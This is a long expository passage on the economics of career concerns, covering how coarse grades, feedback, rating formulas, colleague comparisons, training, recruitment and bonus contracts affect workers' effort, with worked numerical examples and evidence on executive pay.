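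Suppose the school publishes exact marks. Only a mark of 1 is ambiguous, because it could come from a student with productivity 0 who worked or one with productivity 1 who didn't. Every other mark has only one explanation. If employers expect students not to work, working helps only a student with productivity 0, whom employers mistake for a 1, so the expected gain is 1/3. If employers expect students to work, not working harms only a student with productivity 1, whom employers mistake for a 0, so the expected loss is 1/3. Both amounts are less than the cost of effort, ½, so students don't work.

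Now suppose the school reports only whether the mark is at least 1. If employers expect students not to work, they estimate the productivity of a student who passes at 3, the average of 1 and 5. One student in three has productivity 0, and working would raise employers' estimate of that student from 0 to 3. The expected gain is therefore 1, and students would want to work. If employers expect students to work, everyone should pass, and employers' estimate after a pass is 2. A student who doesn't work has a one-in-three chance of failing, which would lower the estimate by 2. The expected loss of 2/3 exceeds the cost of working, so students work.

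The coarse report motivates students because a weak student who barely passes gets the same reputation as a brilliant one. But since everyone passes, employers learn nothing about who is talented.

The example depends on the wide gap between productivities of 1 and 5. Dewatripont and colleagues show that exact marks provide stronger incentives when productivity and noise have log-concave distributions, such as the normal, where the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. In the basic model with both variances equal to 1, telling clients only whether output reached the expected level, instead of its exact value, would reduce effort from 0.5 to 0.32. Yildirim likewise finds that full disclosure is best for a single worker in a two-period model under similar conditions. The reasons for withholding information apply more widely when the worker stays longer or has colleagues.

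### What to tell the worker

An employer also has to decide what to tell the worker. *Performance Feedback with Career Concerns* (Hansen, 2013) studies a junior employee who works for two years in the hope of promotion. Only the employer sees the junior's output. At the end, the employer promotes the junior if it estimates the junior's productivity to be above a threshold, and promotion is worth a fixed amount to the junior. After the first year, the employer can tell the junior their exact output, give only a range, or say nothing.

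Feedback changes how much the junior thinks the second year matters. Suppose both variances are 1, the prize is 1, effort costs a²/2, and the employer's initial estimate is exactly at the threshold. A junior who gets no feedback exerts effort of 0.16 in the second year. With exact feedback, that effort is 0.33 if the estimate is still at the threshold, 0.15 if it is half a unit above or below, and 0.02 if it is a whole unit away, because the decision is then almost settled.

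Second-year effort, averaged over all possible first-year outputs, is 0.16 with or without feedback. Hansen shows that feedback never changes average effort when effort costs are quadratic. But feedback makes effort vary with first-year output, and because each further unit of effort costs more than the last, this variation raises the average cost of second-year effort, by about half in the example. If feedback had no other effect, the employer should give none.

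However, the prospect of feedback also affects effort in the first year. The employer will subtract expected effort from second-year output before judging talent, so the junior benefits if the employer expects little effort. The employer expects juniors to relax when they learn that they are comfortably above the threshold, so a junior can gain by working hard in the first year to get further above it. Below the threshold, the incentive is reversed because the employer expects less effort from juniors who have fallen far behind, and a slightly worse first year makes it easier to impress in the second.

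Hansen looks for the policy that maximizes the joint gain of the employer and junior, assuming that first-year effort would be too low without feedback. The best policy reveals outputs only within a middle band, which lies entirely above the threshold. Juniors who did badly, only just reached the threshold or did exceptionally well all receive the same uninformative message.

The employer never reveals bad results because doing so would weaken first-year effort and also make second-year effort vary. Just above the threshold, exact feedback would make the junior work much harder than usual, while a slightly better first year would hardly change the effort the employer expects. At the top, the junior would almost stop working, and a slightly better result would again hardly change the expected effort. In the middle band, the effort the employer expects falls quickly as results improve, but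 the junior's effort stays close to its usual level. Feedback there therefore strengthens the first-year incentive without making second-year effort vary much.

An employer who must tell juniors either everything or nothing should tell them nothing when effort is burdensome, the prize is large or output reveals a lot about talent. Full feedback is better when juniors' expected ability is high enough at the start, because most of the news will be good. The policy that produces the most effort reveals every result above the threshold, which is more than the best policy reveals. A firm whose juniors get more feedback and work harder than another firm's therefore doesn't necessarily have the better appraisal system.

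These results hold only if the employer sticks to the policy. After the first year, an employer who could lie would want to tell every junior that the decision was close. Hansen suggests that firms could limit this temptation by having a manager with no financial stake in the junior's effort do the appraisal.

### How to weigh old results against new ones

A rating can also withhold information by combining several results into one figure. In *Motivational Ratings*, Hörner and Lambert (2021) find which rating makes a worker with career concerns exert the most effort. They introduce the idea in their 2020 working paper with two signals similar to the log of hours and the aptitude score.

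A translator makes no effort if editors can see the hours and the aptitude score separately. If a rating agency publishes only their sum, editors can't tell whether a high total comes from long hours or high aptitude, so working longer improves the translator's reputation. With all variances and δ equal to 1, effort is 1/3. The agency can raise effort to 0.35 by weighting hours by 0.59 and the aptitude score by 0.41. A larger weight on hours would make the rating respond more to effort, but editors would learn less about aptitude from it and so rely on it less.

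The same method works with results from different years. Suppose a translator works for three years. The second editor sees the first book, and the third editor sees only a rating based on the first two books. The variance of productivity is 4, the noise variance is 1 and δ = 0.5. Editors who could read both books would give them equal weight. The rating that produces the most effort puts a weight of −0.12 on the first book and 1.12 on the second.

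| | Editors see all earlier books | Best rating in the third year |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on first book in the third year | 0.50 | −0.12 |
| Weight on second book in the third year | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| First-year effort | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Second-year effort | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Total effort over three years | 0.73 | 0.80 |

With the rating, a better first book raises the translator's second fee but slightly lowers the third. The third fee is too distant to have much influence on an impatient translator's first-year effort, so the first book is useful in the third-year rating mainly as evidence of talent. Subtracting some of the first book's quality removes part of the talent from the rating but leaves in all the effort that went into the second book.

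Editors know the formula and allow for it, so they still judge productivity correctly on average. The best weight on the first book is negative only if the ratio of the variance of productivity to the variance of noise is greater than (1 + δ)/(1 − δ). This threshold is 3 in the example and would be 19 for a more patient translator with δ = 0.9.

Hörner and Lambert then let productivity drift around a long-run average in a career without end. Measure time so that productivity returns towards its average at a rate of 1. Let r now be the worker's discount rate, and let κ be the rate at which someone trying only to estimate productivity would discount old output. In the best rating, output of age t has a weight proportional to

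e^(−κt) + √r(1 − √r)/(κ − √r) × e^(−rt).

The term e^(−κt) is the weight that output of age t would have in an accurate estimate of productivity. The second term fades at the worker's discount rate, so it adjusts the timing of rewards to the worker's patience. For a patient worker, the second term is positive and keeps old successes in the rating for longer. When r is between 1 and κ, the second term is negative and fades more slowly than the first, so good work eventually counts against the worker.

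If r = 3 and κ = 4, for instance, a good result raises the rating until it is 0.58 units of time old and lowers it from then on. Hörner and Lambert's formulas give a marginal incentive of 0.46, compared with 0.43 if clients see all past output, so effort is modestly higher. The rating is slightly less informative, accounting for 56 per cent of the variance in productivity instead of 60 per cent.

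Adding random noise to a rating only weakens the incentive, so an agency would do this only if effort were already too high. Hörner and Lambert also note that companies often judge managers against their own results from the year before, which similarly turns past success into a disadvantage. They prove that no other rating produces more effort, provided the worker's effort depends only on the date and not on past results.

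### Rating colleagues together

An organisation with several workers can use one person's results in rating another. Suppose an agency employs two translators who trained at the same school. If one produces an excellent translation, the other is probably talented too. But the other is then also held to a higher standard, because their good results are more likely to come from the talent the two share and so are weaker evidence of effort.

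Showing everyone's output to the market can therefore reduce effort, just as the aptitude score did. If all the variances are 1 and the translators' productivities have a correlation of 0.9, editors put a weight of 0.37 on each translator's own book, compared with 0.5 if they see only that book. Showing a colleague's output can also raise effort. If the luck in the two books has a correlation of 0.9 and the productivities are unrelated, the colleague's book helps editors filter out luck, and the weight rises to 0.63.

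Meyer and Vickers (1997), in *Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives*, studied such comparisons when workers care about both their contracts and their reputations. Economists already knew that comparing workers improves contracts, because it protects each worker from shared bad luck. Meyer and Vickers found that comparisons also affect reputational incentives, and that this effect can add to the contractual benefit or offset it, and can be the more important of the two. Yildirim summarises their result as saying that comparisons strengthen reputational incentives when colleagues mainly share luck and weaken them when colleagues mainly share talent.

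Meyer and Vickers assumed that the market sees everyone's output. Yildirim instead lets the organisation design each worker's rating, and first considers confidential ratings, which only the worker's own prospective employers see. Full disclosure to them is never best if colleagues' output is informative about both talent and effort, because a rating based only on the worker's own output would produce more effort. In most cases, a rating that also makes some use of colleagues' output would produce even more.

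The next table applies Yildirim's formulas to the two translators. Their productivities have a correlation of 0.9, their luck is independent, δ = 1 and the cost of effort is a²/2.

| Variance of productivity | Variance of noise | Effort, all output shown | Effort, own output shown | Effort, best confidential rating | Weight on colleague's output in the best rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
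| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

When individual output is noisy, the best rating gives a translator some credit for a colleague's success, because employers would otherwise learn too little from the rating to change their offers much. When output is a good guide to productivity, employers already give the rating a lot of weight, so the organisation can subtract some of the colleague's output. This removes part of the talent that the two share and makes the rating respond more to effort. The best rating switches from credit to penalty where the variances of productivity and noise are equal.

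A colleague's good results are more likely to count against a worker when the two share luck. In the table's first row, the best rating gives the colleague's output a negative weight if the correlation in luck is above 0.3. Under full disclosure, with two otherwise identical workers, employers would do so only if luck were more correlated than talent, which here means a correlation above 0.9. Employers who see everything use a colleague's results only to judge talent, while the organisation also uses them to judge effort.

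Rating design therefore affects whom the organisation should hire. If the market sees all output, closely related talents weaken incentives, so the organisation benefits from hiring people with different backgrounds. Under the best confidential ratings, if luck is independent, similar backgrounds usually strengthen incentives and never weaken them.

#### Why workers prefer public ratings

Making both translators' ratings public would lower effort from 0.80 to 0.54. In the last row of the table, each rating is the translator's own output minus about a quarter of the colleague's, so anyone who sees both ratings can calculate both outputs. Publishing the ratings is therefore equivalent to full disclosure.

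Yildirim proves that the organisation can't avoid such losses by choosing a different public rating. A confidential rating can create any belief about a worker that a public one can, but the reverse isn't true. The best public rating therefore never produces more effort than the best confidential one. As we saw earlier, the choice of report doesn't change workers' average future pay, so they prefer public ratings, which let them work less. In the example, each translator saves 0.175 in effort costs. The organisation prefers confidential ratings because it loses the extra output when ratings are public.

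If all workers find effort equally hard, the best public rating is full disclosure. If they differ more in how hard they find it, publishing less can be better. In one of Yildirim's examples, three workers' productivities have a correlation of 0.6, and one worker finds effort nine times easier than the others. The organisation then publishes one figure based almost entirely on that worker's output and another showing the difference between the other two. Total effort is 4.79, compared with 4.62 under full disclosure, because the incentive is stronger for the worker who finds effort easiest.

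Yildirim compares confidential ratings to pay secrecy, since an employee's pay can reveal as much about their reputation as a rating does. About 60 per cent of private-sector workers in the United States report that their employer bans or discourages discussing pay, while governments increasingly require openness. This difference between employers and governments fits the conflict in the model, but employers may also want secrecy because it helps them in pay negotiations.

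The results are also relevant to forced rankings, which several large technology companies abandoned in the 2010s and others have since strengthened. In Yildirim's model, comparing workers can improve incentives when individual results are reliable, but can waste useful information about shared talent when those results are unreliable. The model gives more weight to colleagues' results when workers' efforts help one another. Workers in the model can't choose their colleagues, but Yildirim cites a report that leading developers at Microsoft avoided working together for fear of lowering their rankings.

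### A firm that sends private messages

In all these models, ratings work by affecting what people believe about talent. Vong (2025), in *Dynamic mediation and moral hazard*, instead studies a firm that controls information between a worker and a series of clients. The chance of a good result depends only on whether the worker makes an effort, so clients have no talent to learn about. The worker's incentive comes from fear that future clients will refuse to hire them, not from career concerns.

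Each client hires the worker at most once, at a fixed wage. Suppose the wage is 1 and shirking is worth an extra 0.2 to the worker. A job turns out well 80 per cent of the time with effort and 40 per cent without it. A good result is worth 1 to the client and a bad one costs the client 1, so hiring is worthwhile if the worker makes an effort but not if the worker is sure to shirk.

Without a firm between the clients and the worker, the best arrangement is for clients to hire the worker and expect effort, but sometimes to refuse to hire after bad results. These refusals waste good opportunities, because the worker may only have been unlucky. In the example, they cost the worker at least 0.1 per period on average, a tenth of the wage, however patient the worker is.

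A firm that can send private messages reduces this waste. Early in the relationship, it sometimes tells the worker that the current job won't count, so the worker can shirk without penalty. The client doesn't know about the message and still hires the worker, as long as the chance of shirking is small enough (at most 75 per cent in the example). At other times, the firm asks for effort, and a bad result reduces what the worker can expect in future. The chance of an easy job later gives the worker more reason to stay in good standing, so the firm needs fewer refusals to motivate effort.

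The secrecy is essential because a client who knew the job didn't count would refuse to hire. The firm, rather than the worker, also has to decide who gets an easy job. If the worker could choose when to shirk, clients would keep hiring only if the worker sometimes made an effort and sometimes didn't. A worker who does both must be indifferent between them, so would gain nothing from the chance to shirk.

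The firm eventually stops needing private messages, because even a worker who always makes an effort when asked will at some point have enough bad luck to lose the prospect of easy jobs. After that, the firm has nothing to hide from the worker or the clients, and each client either hires the worker and gets effort or refuses to hire. Vong finds that the worker and the average client both benefit from the firm's involvement only if the future matters enough to them. Otherwise, the losses of early clients whose jobs secretly didn't count outweigh the benefit of fewer refusals.

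## What if effort and productivity reinforce each other?

In the basic model, an extra month of work improves a mediocre translator's book as much as a brilliant one's. Economists call effort and productivity complements when effort instead achieves more for abler workers, as it does in much skilled work. A gifted translator may use an extra month to make a poem far better, while someone with no ear for verse produces more drafts without improving it.

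When effort and talent are complements, editors learn more about translators' talent if all of them try hard, because their results differ more. If none of them does, gifted and ungifted translators produce similar work, and editors can't tell them apart. The reward for effort can therefore depend on how much effort editors expect. In the additive model it doesn't, because effort there doesn't change how much the results reveal about talent.

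### Two expectations that can both come true

Suppose a translator is equally likely to have high or low productivity and, as before, nobody knows which. Each book either succeeds or fails. Without effort, the chance of success is 0.2 for both types. With effort, it is 0.8 for the high type and 0.4 for the low type. Later pay rises in proportion to the editors' belief that the translator has high productivity. Let V be the difference in later pay between when editors are sure productivity is high and when they are sure it is low.

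If editors expect effort, a success raises their belief in high productivity from 1/2 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3, and a failure lowers it to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 1/4. Later pay is therefore 5/12 of V higher after a success than after a failure. Effort raises the translator's average chance of success from 0.2 to 0.6, so it is worth 0.4 × 5/12 × V = V/6.

If editors expect no effort, they think both types had the same chance of success, so they attribute the result to luck and their belief stays at 1/2. A translator who secretly works hard will probably produce a better book, but this won't improve their reputation, so they gain nothing from the effort.

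| What editors expect | Belief after success | Belief after failure | Value of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 2/3 | 1/4 | V/6 |
| Effort with probability 1/2 | 5/8 | 5/12 | V/12 |
| No effort | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

If effort costs less than V/6, there are two equilibria. In one, the translator works and editors expect it, and in the other, the translator slacks and editors expect that. Both are stable, in that slight doubt among editors doesn't change what the translator does. For example, if effort costs V/12, the translator works when editors think effort is more likely than not, and slacks when they think it is less likely.

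The translator is better off in the equilibrium with effort. Suppose a success is worth 1 to the editor, V is 1, and effort costs 0.1. Editors who expect effort pay 0.6 in advance, which leaves the translator 0.5 after the cost of effort. Editors who expect none pay 0.2. The translator's average reputation afterwards is the same in both cases. Two groups of equally talented translators could therefore earn very different fees just because editors expect more of one group, and nobody in the other group could escape by working harder alone.

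The example assumes that talent makes no difference without effort. A book translated without effort therefore reveals nothing about the translator's talent, and V has to come from a later job in which talent counts even without effort. If highly productive translators succeeded 30 per cent of the time without effort, instead of 20 per cent, effort would be worth about 0.05V when editors expected none and 0.15V when they expected it. There would still be two stable equilibria if effort cost between these amounts, but translators would always work if it cost less than the lower amount.

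Gan and Li find that an employer who pays the smallest bonus that could motivate effort faces this problem whenever effort makes performance more informative about skill. (A later section explains how bonuses can remove the bad equilibrium.)

### When effort multiplies productivity

Gan and Li credit Part II of Dewatripont and colleagues' work with the first example of several equilibria in a career-concerns model. In that model, effort multiplies talent instead of adding to it. In Bonatti and Hörner's explanation of the mechanism, failure damages a reputation more when the market expected hard work.

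The normal distribution shows how this works when effort can take any value. Let output be y = θa + ε, and suppose editors expect effort a*. One more unit of output then raises the translator's reputation by a*σθ²/(a*²σθ² + σε²). One more unit of effort raises output by m on average, where m is the translator's current reputation. In equilibrium,

c′(a*) = δma*σθ²/(a*²σθ² + σε²).

The expected effort a* now appears on the right-hand side, so we can no longer solve for effort first and expectations afterwards. Let δ and both variances be 1, m be 2 and the cost of effort be a²/2. The condition becomes a* = 2a*/(1 + a*²), which holds at a* = 0 and a* = 1.

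Zero effort is unstable here because the first bit of effort costs almost nothing. If editors expected effort of 0.1, the translator would choose about 0.2. Editors would then expect 0.2, and the translator would choose more again, until effort reached 1. But suppose every unit of effort costs an additional 0.1, so that even the first bit has a noticeable cost. There are then equilibria at 0, 0.10 and 0.89. The middle one is unstable, but the other two are stable.

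Reputation now also affects how hard a translator works. With the original cost, a translator with a reputation of 5 can sustain effort of 2, while one with a reputation of 1 makes no effort. In the additive model, they would work equally hard.

#### Too much effort from some workers and too little from others

Holmstrom had already considered output y = aθ, with no noise and with productivity that drifts from year to year. If effort costs a²/2, efficient effort equals θ, so more productive people should work harder. Holmstrom states, without giving the derivation, that if everyone follows this rule, the worker's marginal return to effort is θ² + D, where D is the variance of the yearly drift, while the marginal product of effort is only θ.

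Suppose D is 0.1. For a worker with a productivity of 2, one more unit of effort brings a return of 4.1 but adds only 2 to output, so the worker puts in too much effort. For a worker with a productivity of 0.5, the return is 0.35 and the gain in output is 0.5, so the worker puts in too little. Holmstrom concludes that effort varies more between workers than it should. One reason is that clients pay a highly regarded worker for both greater productivity and the greater effort that accompanies it. If effort equals θ, output is θ², so pay rises more and more steeply with reputation.

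However, Holmstrom's formula gives too little effort only over a limited range of productivity. When D is 0.1, that range is from about 0.11 to 0.89. When D is above 0.25, the formula gives too much effort at every level of productivity.

In Holmstrom's other example, with output f(θ) + a, effort is too high if the slope of f is strongly convex and too low if the slope is strongly concave. He compares such distortions to those in a pure signalling model, where students work hard for grades and their work brings a private reward but has no productive value.

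### A career that depends on one breakthrough

Effort and talent are also complements in Bonatti and Hörner's breakthrough model, which the section on long careers introduced, yet it has only one equilibrium. Only talented researchers can succeed, and they do so at rate λ + u, where u is effort and λ is the rate at which breakthroughs come without any. While no breakthrough comes, the belief p that the researcher is talented falls at the rate

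p(1 − p)(λ + u).

If p is 1/2 and λ is 0.2 a year, the belief falls at a rate of 0.05 a year if employers expect no effort, and 0.1 a year if they expect effort of 0.2. As in the example with two equilibria, failure does more damage when employers expect hard work. But Bonatti and Hörner's researcher can adjust effort continuously, and expected effort at any single moment hardly changes the belief. Effort at other times affects the incentive much more.

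#### Why later effort discourages earlier effort

Before a breakthrough, competing employers pay the researcher p(λ + u), the expected value of the work if a breakthrough is worth 1. After it, they pay v. The gain from already having had the breakthrough at some later date is therefore

v − p(λ + u) + c(u).

The researcher receives v instead of the earlier pay, and no longer bears the cost of trying for a breakthrough.

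Suppose v and λ are both 0.2, p is 1/2 at that later date and effort costs u²/2. If employers expect no effort at that date, the gain is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 a year. If they expect effort of 0.2, they pay 0.2 to a researcher who has not yet succeeded, and the gain falls to 0.02. The researcher then has less reason to seek a breakthrough now, so Bonatti and Hörner call efforts at different dates substitutes. In general, another unit of expected effort raises later pay by p, which reduces the gain as long as that unit costs the researcher less than p.

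This effect needs at least three periods, because nobody makes an effort in the last one, so it could not appear in the two-period model of Dewatripont and colleagues. Bonatti and Hörner report that in three-period versions of their own model, expected effort can both encourage actual effort at the same date and discourage it at earlier dates.

In their model, raising pay at every date before a breakthrough reduces effort at every date, because the researcher has more to lose by succeeding. Suppose employers expect the efficient amount of effort, which may be highest at the start, and pay accordingly. The researcher will work little at first, to avoid losing the high pay by succeeding. As pay declines, the researcher works harder, and later eases off as hope of a breakthrough fades. This isn't the effort employers expected, so efficient effort can't be an equilibrium.

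#### Why only one pattern of effort survives

To prove that there is only one equilibrium, Bonatti and Hörner work backwards from the belief at the end of the career. Each possible final belief is consistent with just one path of effort and pay. They calculate how long each path takes to get from the initial belief to the final one, and show that no two paths take the same time. A career of a given length therefore has only one possible path. The proof assumes that λ is above zero, which means a talented researcher may succeed even without effort.

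A researcher who secretly slacks off also ends up with a different belief about their own talent than the market has. Employers who see a year of failure think the researcher worked hard that year. The researcher knows otherwise, so they remain more hopeful about having talent and have a different view of what future effort can achieve. In the additive normal model, slacking also gives the worker private information about productivity, but this doesn't change the value of later effort.

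After a breakthrough, nobody doubts the researcher's talent, and effort stops. Further breakthroughs then come only at rate λ, so competitive pay, v, equals λ if the researcher stays in the same kind of work. Bonatti and Hörner show that this is true in their continuous-time model even if the career never ends.

### Training the best and training the weakest

A firm can make its staff more productive by helping its best people or its weakest. Bar-Isaac and Ganuza (2008), in *Recruitment, training and career concerns*, show that these two policies can raise average ability equally but have opposite effects on effort. Their model covers both the case where effort and ability are substitutes and the case where they are complements.

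In routine work, ability means knowing how to do a task without trying hard. For example, a translator who knows the legal terms in a contract can translate it easily, while one who doesn't can compensate by spending hours with reference books. In creative work, such as writing advertisements, ability means having an idea that makes hard work worthwhile, and effort achieves nothing without one.

In a simple version of the model, half the workers are able and half are weak. In routine work, able workers succeed with probability q, whatever their effort, and weak ones succeed with probability b + e, where e is effort. In creative work, able workers succeed with probability b + e and weak ones with probability q. Effort costs e². Each worker works for two periods and makes no effort in the second, so pay in the second period depends only on how likely employers think the worker is to succeed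 without effort.

The table shows what happens when training adds 0.1 to one group's success probability in both periods. The effort figures come from applying Bar-Isaac and Ganuza's equilibrium condition to these numbers.

| Kind of work | Success without effort, able | Success without effort, weak | Effort before training | Effort after training the able | Effort after training the weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
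| Routine | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Creative | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.068 | 0.007 |

Training able workers increases effort in both kinds of work, and training weak workers reduces it. In routine work, able workers might take a course that makes them more reliable at tasks they already know, while weak workers might get better reference software. Either policy adds 0.05 to the average chance of success without effort. But training weak workers also narrows the gap between the two groups, so workers have less to gain by looking able.

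Bar-Isaac and Ganuza distinguish two reasons for this. The information effect is that a wider gap in the first period makes success better evidence of ability. The value effect is that employers pay more for ability when the gap is wider in the second period. In the routine example, the information effect of training the able would alone raise effort from 0.14 to 0.17, and the value effect alone would raise it to 0.16.

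Complementarity between effort and ability can produce several equilibria, but creative work has only one in this model. Able workers succeed more often even without effort, so employers learn something about ability from the result, however much effort they expect, and the worker always has some incentive. Each extra unit of effort is also harder for the worker than the last, and under Bar-Isaac and Ganuza's assumptions this prevents higher expectations from sustaining a second level of effort.

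The model depends on competent workers being more productive than inept ones even without effort. Bar-Isaac and Ganuza point out that several earlier reputation models assume that a competent worker who makes no effort is no better than an inept one. With only two periods, employers would then pay the same in the second period whatever they believed about competence, so nobody would have a reason to make an effort in the first.

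#### Looking for stars or avoiding failures

Recruitment affects incentives by changing the mix of people a firm hires. Bar-Isaac and Ganuza consider routine work in which 10 per cent of recruits know how to do none of the tasks, 80 per cent know how to do half and 10 per cent know how to do all of them. The firm can cut the share of the weakest recruits to 5 per cent or raise the share of the strongest to 15 per cent, adjusting the middle group to make up the difference. Average ability rises by the same amount either way.

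Screening out the weakest recruits reduces the variance of ability from 0.050 to 0.037, while finding more stars raises it to 0.062. Effort falls by about a quarter under the first policy and rises by just over a fifth under the second, given the success probabilities and effort cost of the routine example. A firm that cares about effort should therefore prefer to look for stars if the two searches cost the same. This advice depends on stars and hopeless recruits both being rare. If most recruits were already stars, hiring more of them would make the staff more alike and weaken the incentive.

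Outside employers also have to know about the policy. If they don't know that a firm has trained its best people or changed how it recruits, they will judge its staff as before, and the reward for a success won't change.

In creative work, a longer career could weaken a worker's incentive to prove herself early on. Once everyone knows she is excellent, she has no reputation left to build, so employers expect no effort and pay her less than they would pay an excellent worker who tried. She could therefore be better off if employers were still somewhat unsure of her ability. Bar-Isaac and Ganuza looked for such cases in a three-period version of the model and found none, but they did not prove that their results hold for longer careers.

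## How should pay be set when reputation already motivates?

If a contract can tie pay to output, such as a book's sales, a publisher can pay a translator a bonus as well as a fee. A translator who already works hard for reputation needs a smaller bonus. Gibbons and Murphy (1991), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, worked out how much smaller by adding contracts to Holmstrom's model. They found that the best contract sets the total incentive, which is the bonus plus the reward from reputation.

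### Two books and two bonus rates

Output is still y = θ + a + ε, but the translator now dislikes risk. Each contract covers one book and pays a fixed fee plus b times output, where b is the bonus rate. As in the first section, risk lowers the translator's payoff by ½r times the variance of pay. For simplicity, let δ = 1 and let effort lower the payoff by a²/2, so that effort equals the total incentive.

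Start with the second book, when no later fee is at stake. The translator's pay is uncertain because of luck and because nobody yet knows θ exactly. After the first book, the variance of beliefs about θ is v = σθ²σε²/(σθ² + σε²). The rule for the best share from the first section then gives

b₂ = 1/(1 + r(v + σε²)).

Publishers compete, so expected pay equals expected output. The bonus accounts for a share b₂ of that output and the fixed fee for the rest, which makes the fixed fee (1 − b₂) times the output that publishers expect. One more unit of output on the first book raises reputation by w, the weight on output, and so raises the next fixed fee by (1 − b₂)w. The total incentive on the first book is therefore

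B = b₁ + (1 − b₂)w.

Apart from fixed amounts, the translator's pay for both books is B(θ + ε₁) + b₂(θ + ε₂). Its variance is (B + b₂)²σθ² + (B² + b₂²)σε². Choosing B to maximise output less the costs of effort and risk gives B = (1 − rb₂σθ²)/(1 + r(σθ² + σε²)). Subtracting the reward from reputation leaves the first bonus rate:

b₁ = 1/(1 + r(σθ² + σε²)) − (1 − b₂)w − rb₂σθ²/(1 + r(σθ² + σε²)).

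The first term is the usual trade-off between risk and incentive. It is lower than b₂ because the publishers and the translator know less about θ before the first book, so pay is riskier. The second term subtracts the incentive that reputation already provides.

The last term lowers the first bonus to partly insure the translator against the risk of turning out to be unproductive. The second bonus already exposes them to that risk, and a bonus on the first book adds to it, because an unproductive translator will probably do badly on both books.

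The table shows the three terms when both variances are 1.

| Dislike of risk, r | Risk and incentive | Deduction for reputation | Deduction for insurance | First bonus rate | Second bonus rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.13 | −0.10 | 0.40 |

In the top row, the translator doesn't mind risk and keeps all the output from each book. Publishers' opinions then have no effect on pay, so career concerns disappear. Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in *Assessing Managerial Ability*, point out that career concerns return as soon as the worker keeps less than all the output. In the bottom row, the first bonus is negative. The translator gives back a tenth of the first book's output in exchange for a higher fixed fee, because reputation alone creates more risk than they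 want.

The second bonus rate doesn't depend on how the first book turned out. A good first book raises only the fixed fee. This follows from the assumption that the translator's dislike of risk doesn't change with wealth.

Gibbons and Murphy also assume that the bonus rate is the same at every level of output. Gibbons (1996), in *Incentives and Careers in Organizations*, explains that when a worker chooses effort only once, a contract with a sharp penalty below some threshold can in theory do better than a constant rate. But when the worker chooses effort daily over a year, the threshold contract gives them no reason to keep working once they pass the threshold, while a constant rate rewards every day's work equally.

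### Stronger bonuses toward retirement

Applying the same steps to a career of five books, from the last to the first, gives the following rates when r = 0.1.

| Year | Bonus rate | Incentive from reputation | Total incentive and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |

The bonus rate rises as the incentive from reputation fades. Gibbons describes the total incentive as roughly constant, which fits the last three years in this example but not the first. A beginner's productivity is the most uncertain and affects the most years of future pay, so the need for insurance keeps the total incentive lower at the start. Effort therefore rises over the translator's career, whereas it fell without bonuses.

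Linking pay to performance most closely in the later years depends on contracts that last one period, after which competing publishers reset the fixed fee. The best long-term contract can instead make the link closest in the early years.

### Evidence from executives and managers

Nobody can observe an executive's effort, so nobody can directly measure how much reputation adds to it. An indirect test is whether bonuses rise towards retirement, as predicted. Gibbons and Murphy studied the pay of chief executives at large US corporations. Hermalin and Weisbach report that salary and bonus were significantly more sensitive to the company's stock-market performance for chief executives at the end of their careers than for those in the middle. Gibbons cites a study by Gompers and Lerner that found a similar pattern among venture capitalists.

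The pattern fits the theory, but Hermalin and Weisbach note that it could have other causes. Successful executives gain power over their boards and may use it to get more pay. Boards also dismiss most failing chief executives in their first few years, so they may have to promise good rewards later to those who survive. In either case, pay could become more closely linked to performance even if boards ignored fading career concerns.

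A test based on pay also has to separate contractual bonuses from raises that reflect a better reputation, which a simple correlation between pay and performance can't do. A board may raise an executive's salary after a good year just because it now thinks more highly of them, and such revisions are largest early on. An earlier study by Murphy (1986) found that the link between pay and performance was strongest early in a chief executive's tenure. Both findings can be true, because a person who becomes chief executive late in life may be new to the job but close to retirement.

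Boschen and Smith (1995) found that a chief executive's pay was higher for four or five years after an unexpectedly good year, and that the total increase was about ten times the immediate one. Most of the reward therefore came later, which makes the deduction for reputation in Gibbons and Murphy's formula plausible.

Retirement doesn't always end an executive's career concerns. Brickley, Coles and Linck (1998) present evidence in *What Happens to CEOs After They Retire?* that chief executives care about the board seats they may hold after leaving. If so, the final bonus needs to replace less of the reputational incentive than the table suggests.

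#### Bonuses that shrink later in a career

Camargo and colleagues find that bonuses made up only about 4 per cent of total pay for managers at the service firm they study. The bonus share rose with experience at first and then fell, whereas Gibbons and Murphy's theory predicts that it should keep rising. Data from another firm and from two American household surveys show the same rise and fall.

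In the competitive model, expected pay equals expected output, so the bonus's average share of pay equals the bonus rate. This makes the comparison with the theory fairly direct, though less so if a firm pays bonuses only on output above some target, as many do.

Camargo and colleagues explain the pattern by assuming that workers gain skills through effort on the job. A bonus early in a career then raises current output and improves the worker's skills for the rest of that career. As retirement approaches, new skills are useful for fewer years, so the firm has less reason to pay for effort. This can outweigh the need for bonuses to replace fading career concerns.

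In their estimates, bonuses are small at every age mainly to insure workers against uncertain productivity, the last term in the formula for b₁. Ordinary luck in output matters much less. Without the benefit from skills, the best early bonuses would be negative, as in the bottom row of the first table. The effort that these small bonuses encourage still accounts for more than 30 per cent of wage growth over a career in the model, mostly because it builds skills.

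Gibbons and Murphy's evidence on chief executives and these data on managers may each hold for their own group. A chief executive near retirement probably has fewer skills left to acquire than a young manager, so the main effect among chief executives could be that pay incentives replace career concerns. However, bonuses decline among older managers, so pay incentives don't always strengthen towards retirement.

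#### What late bonuses do to investment

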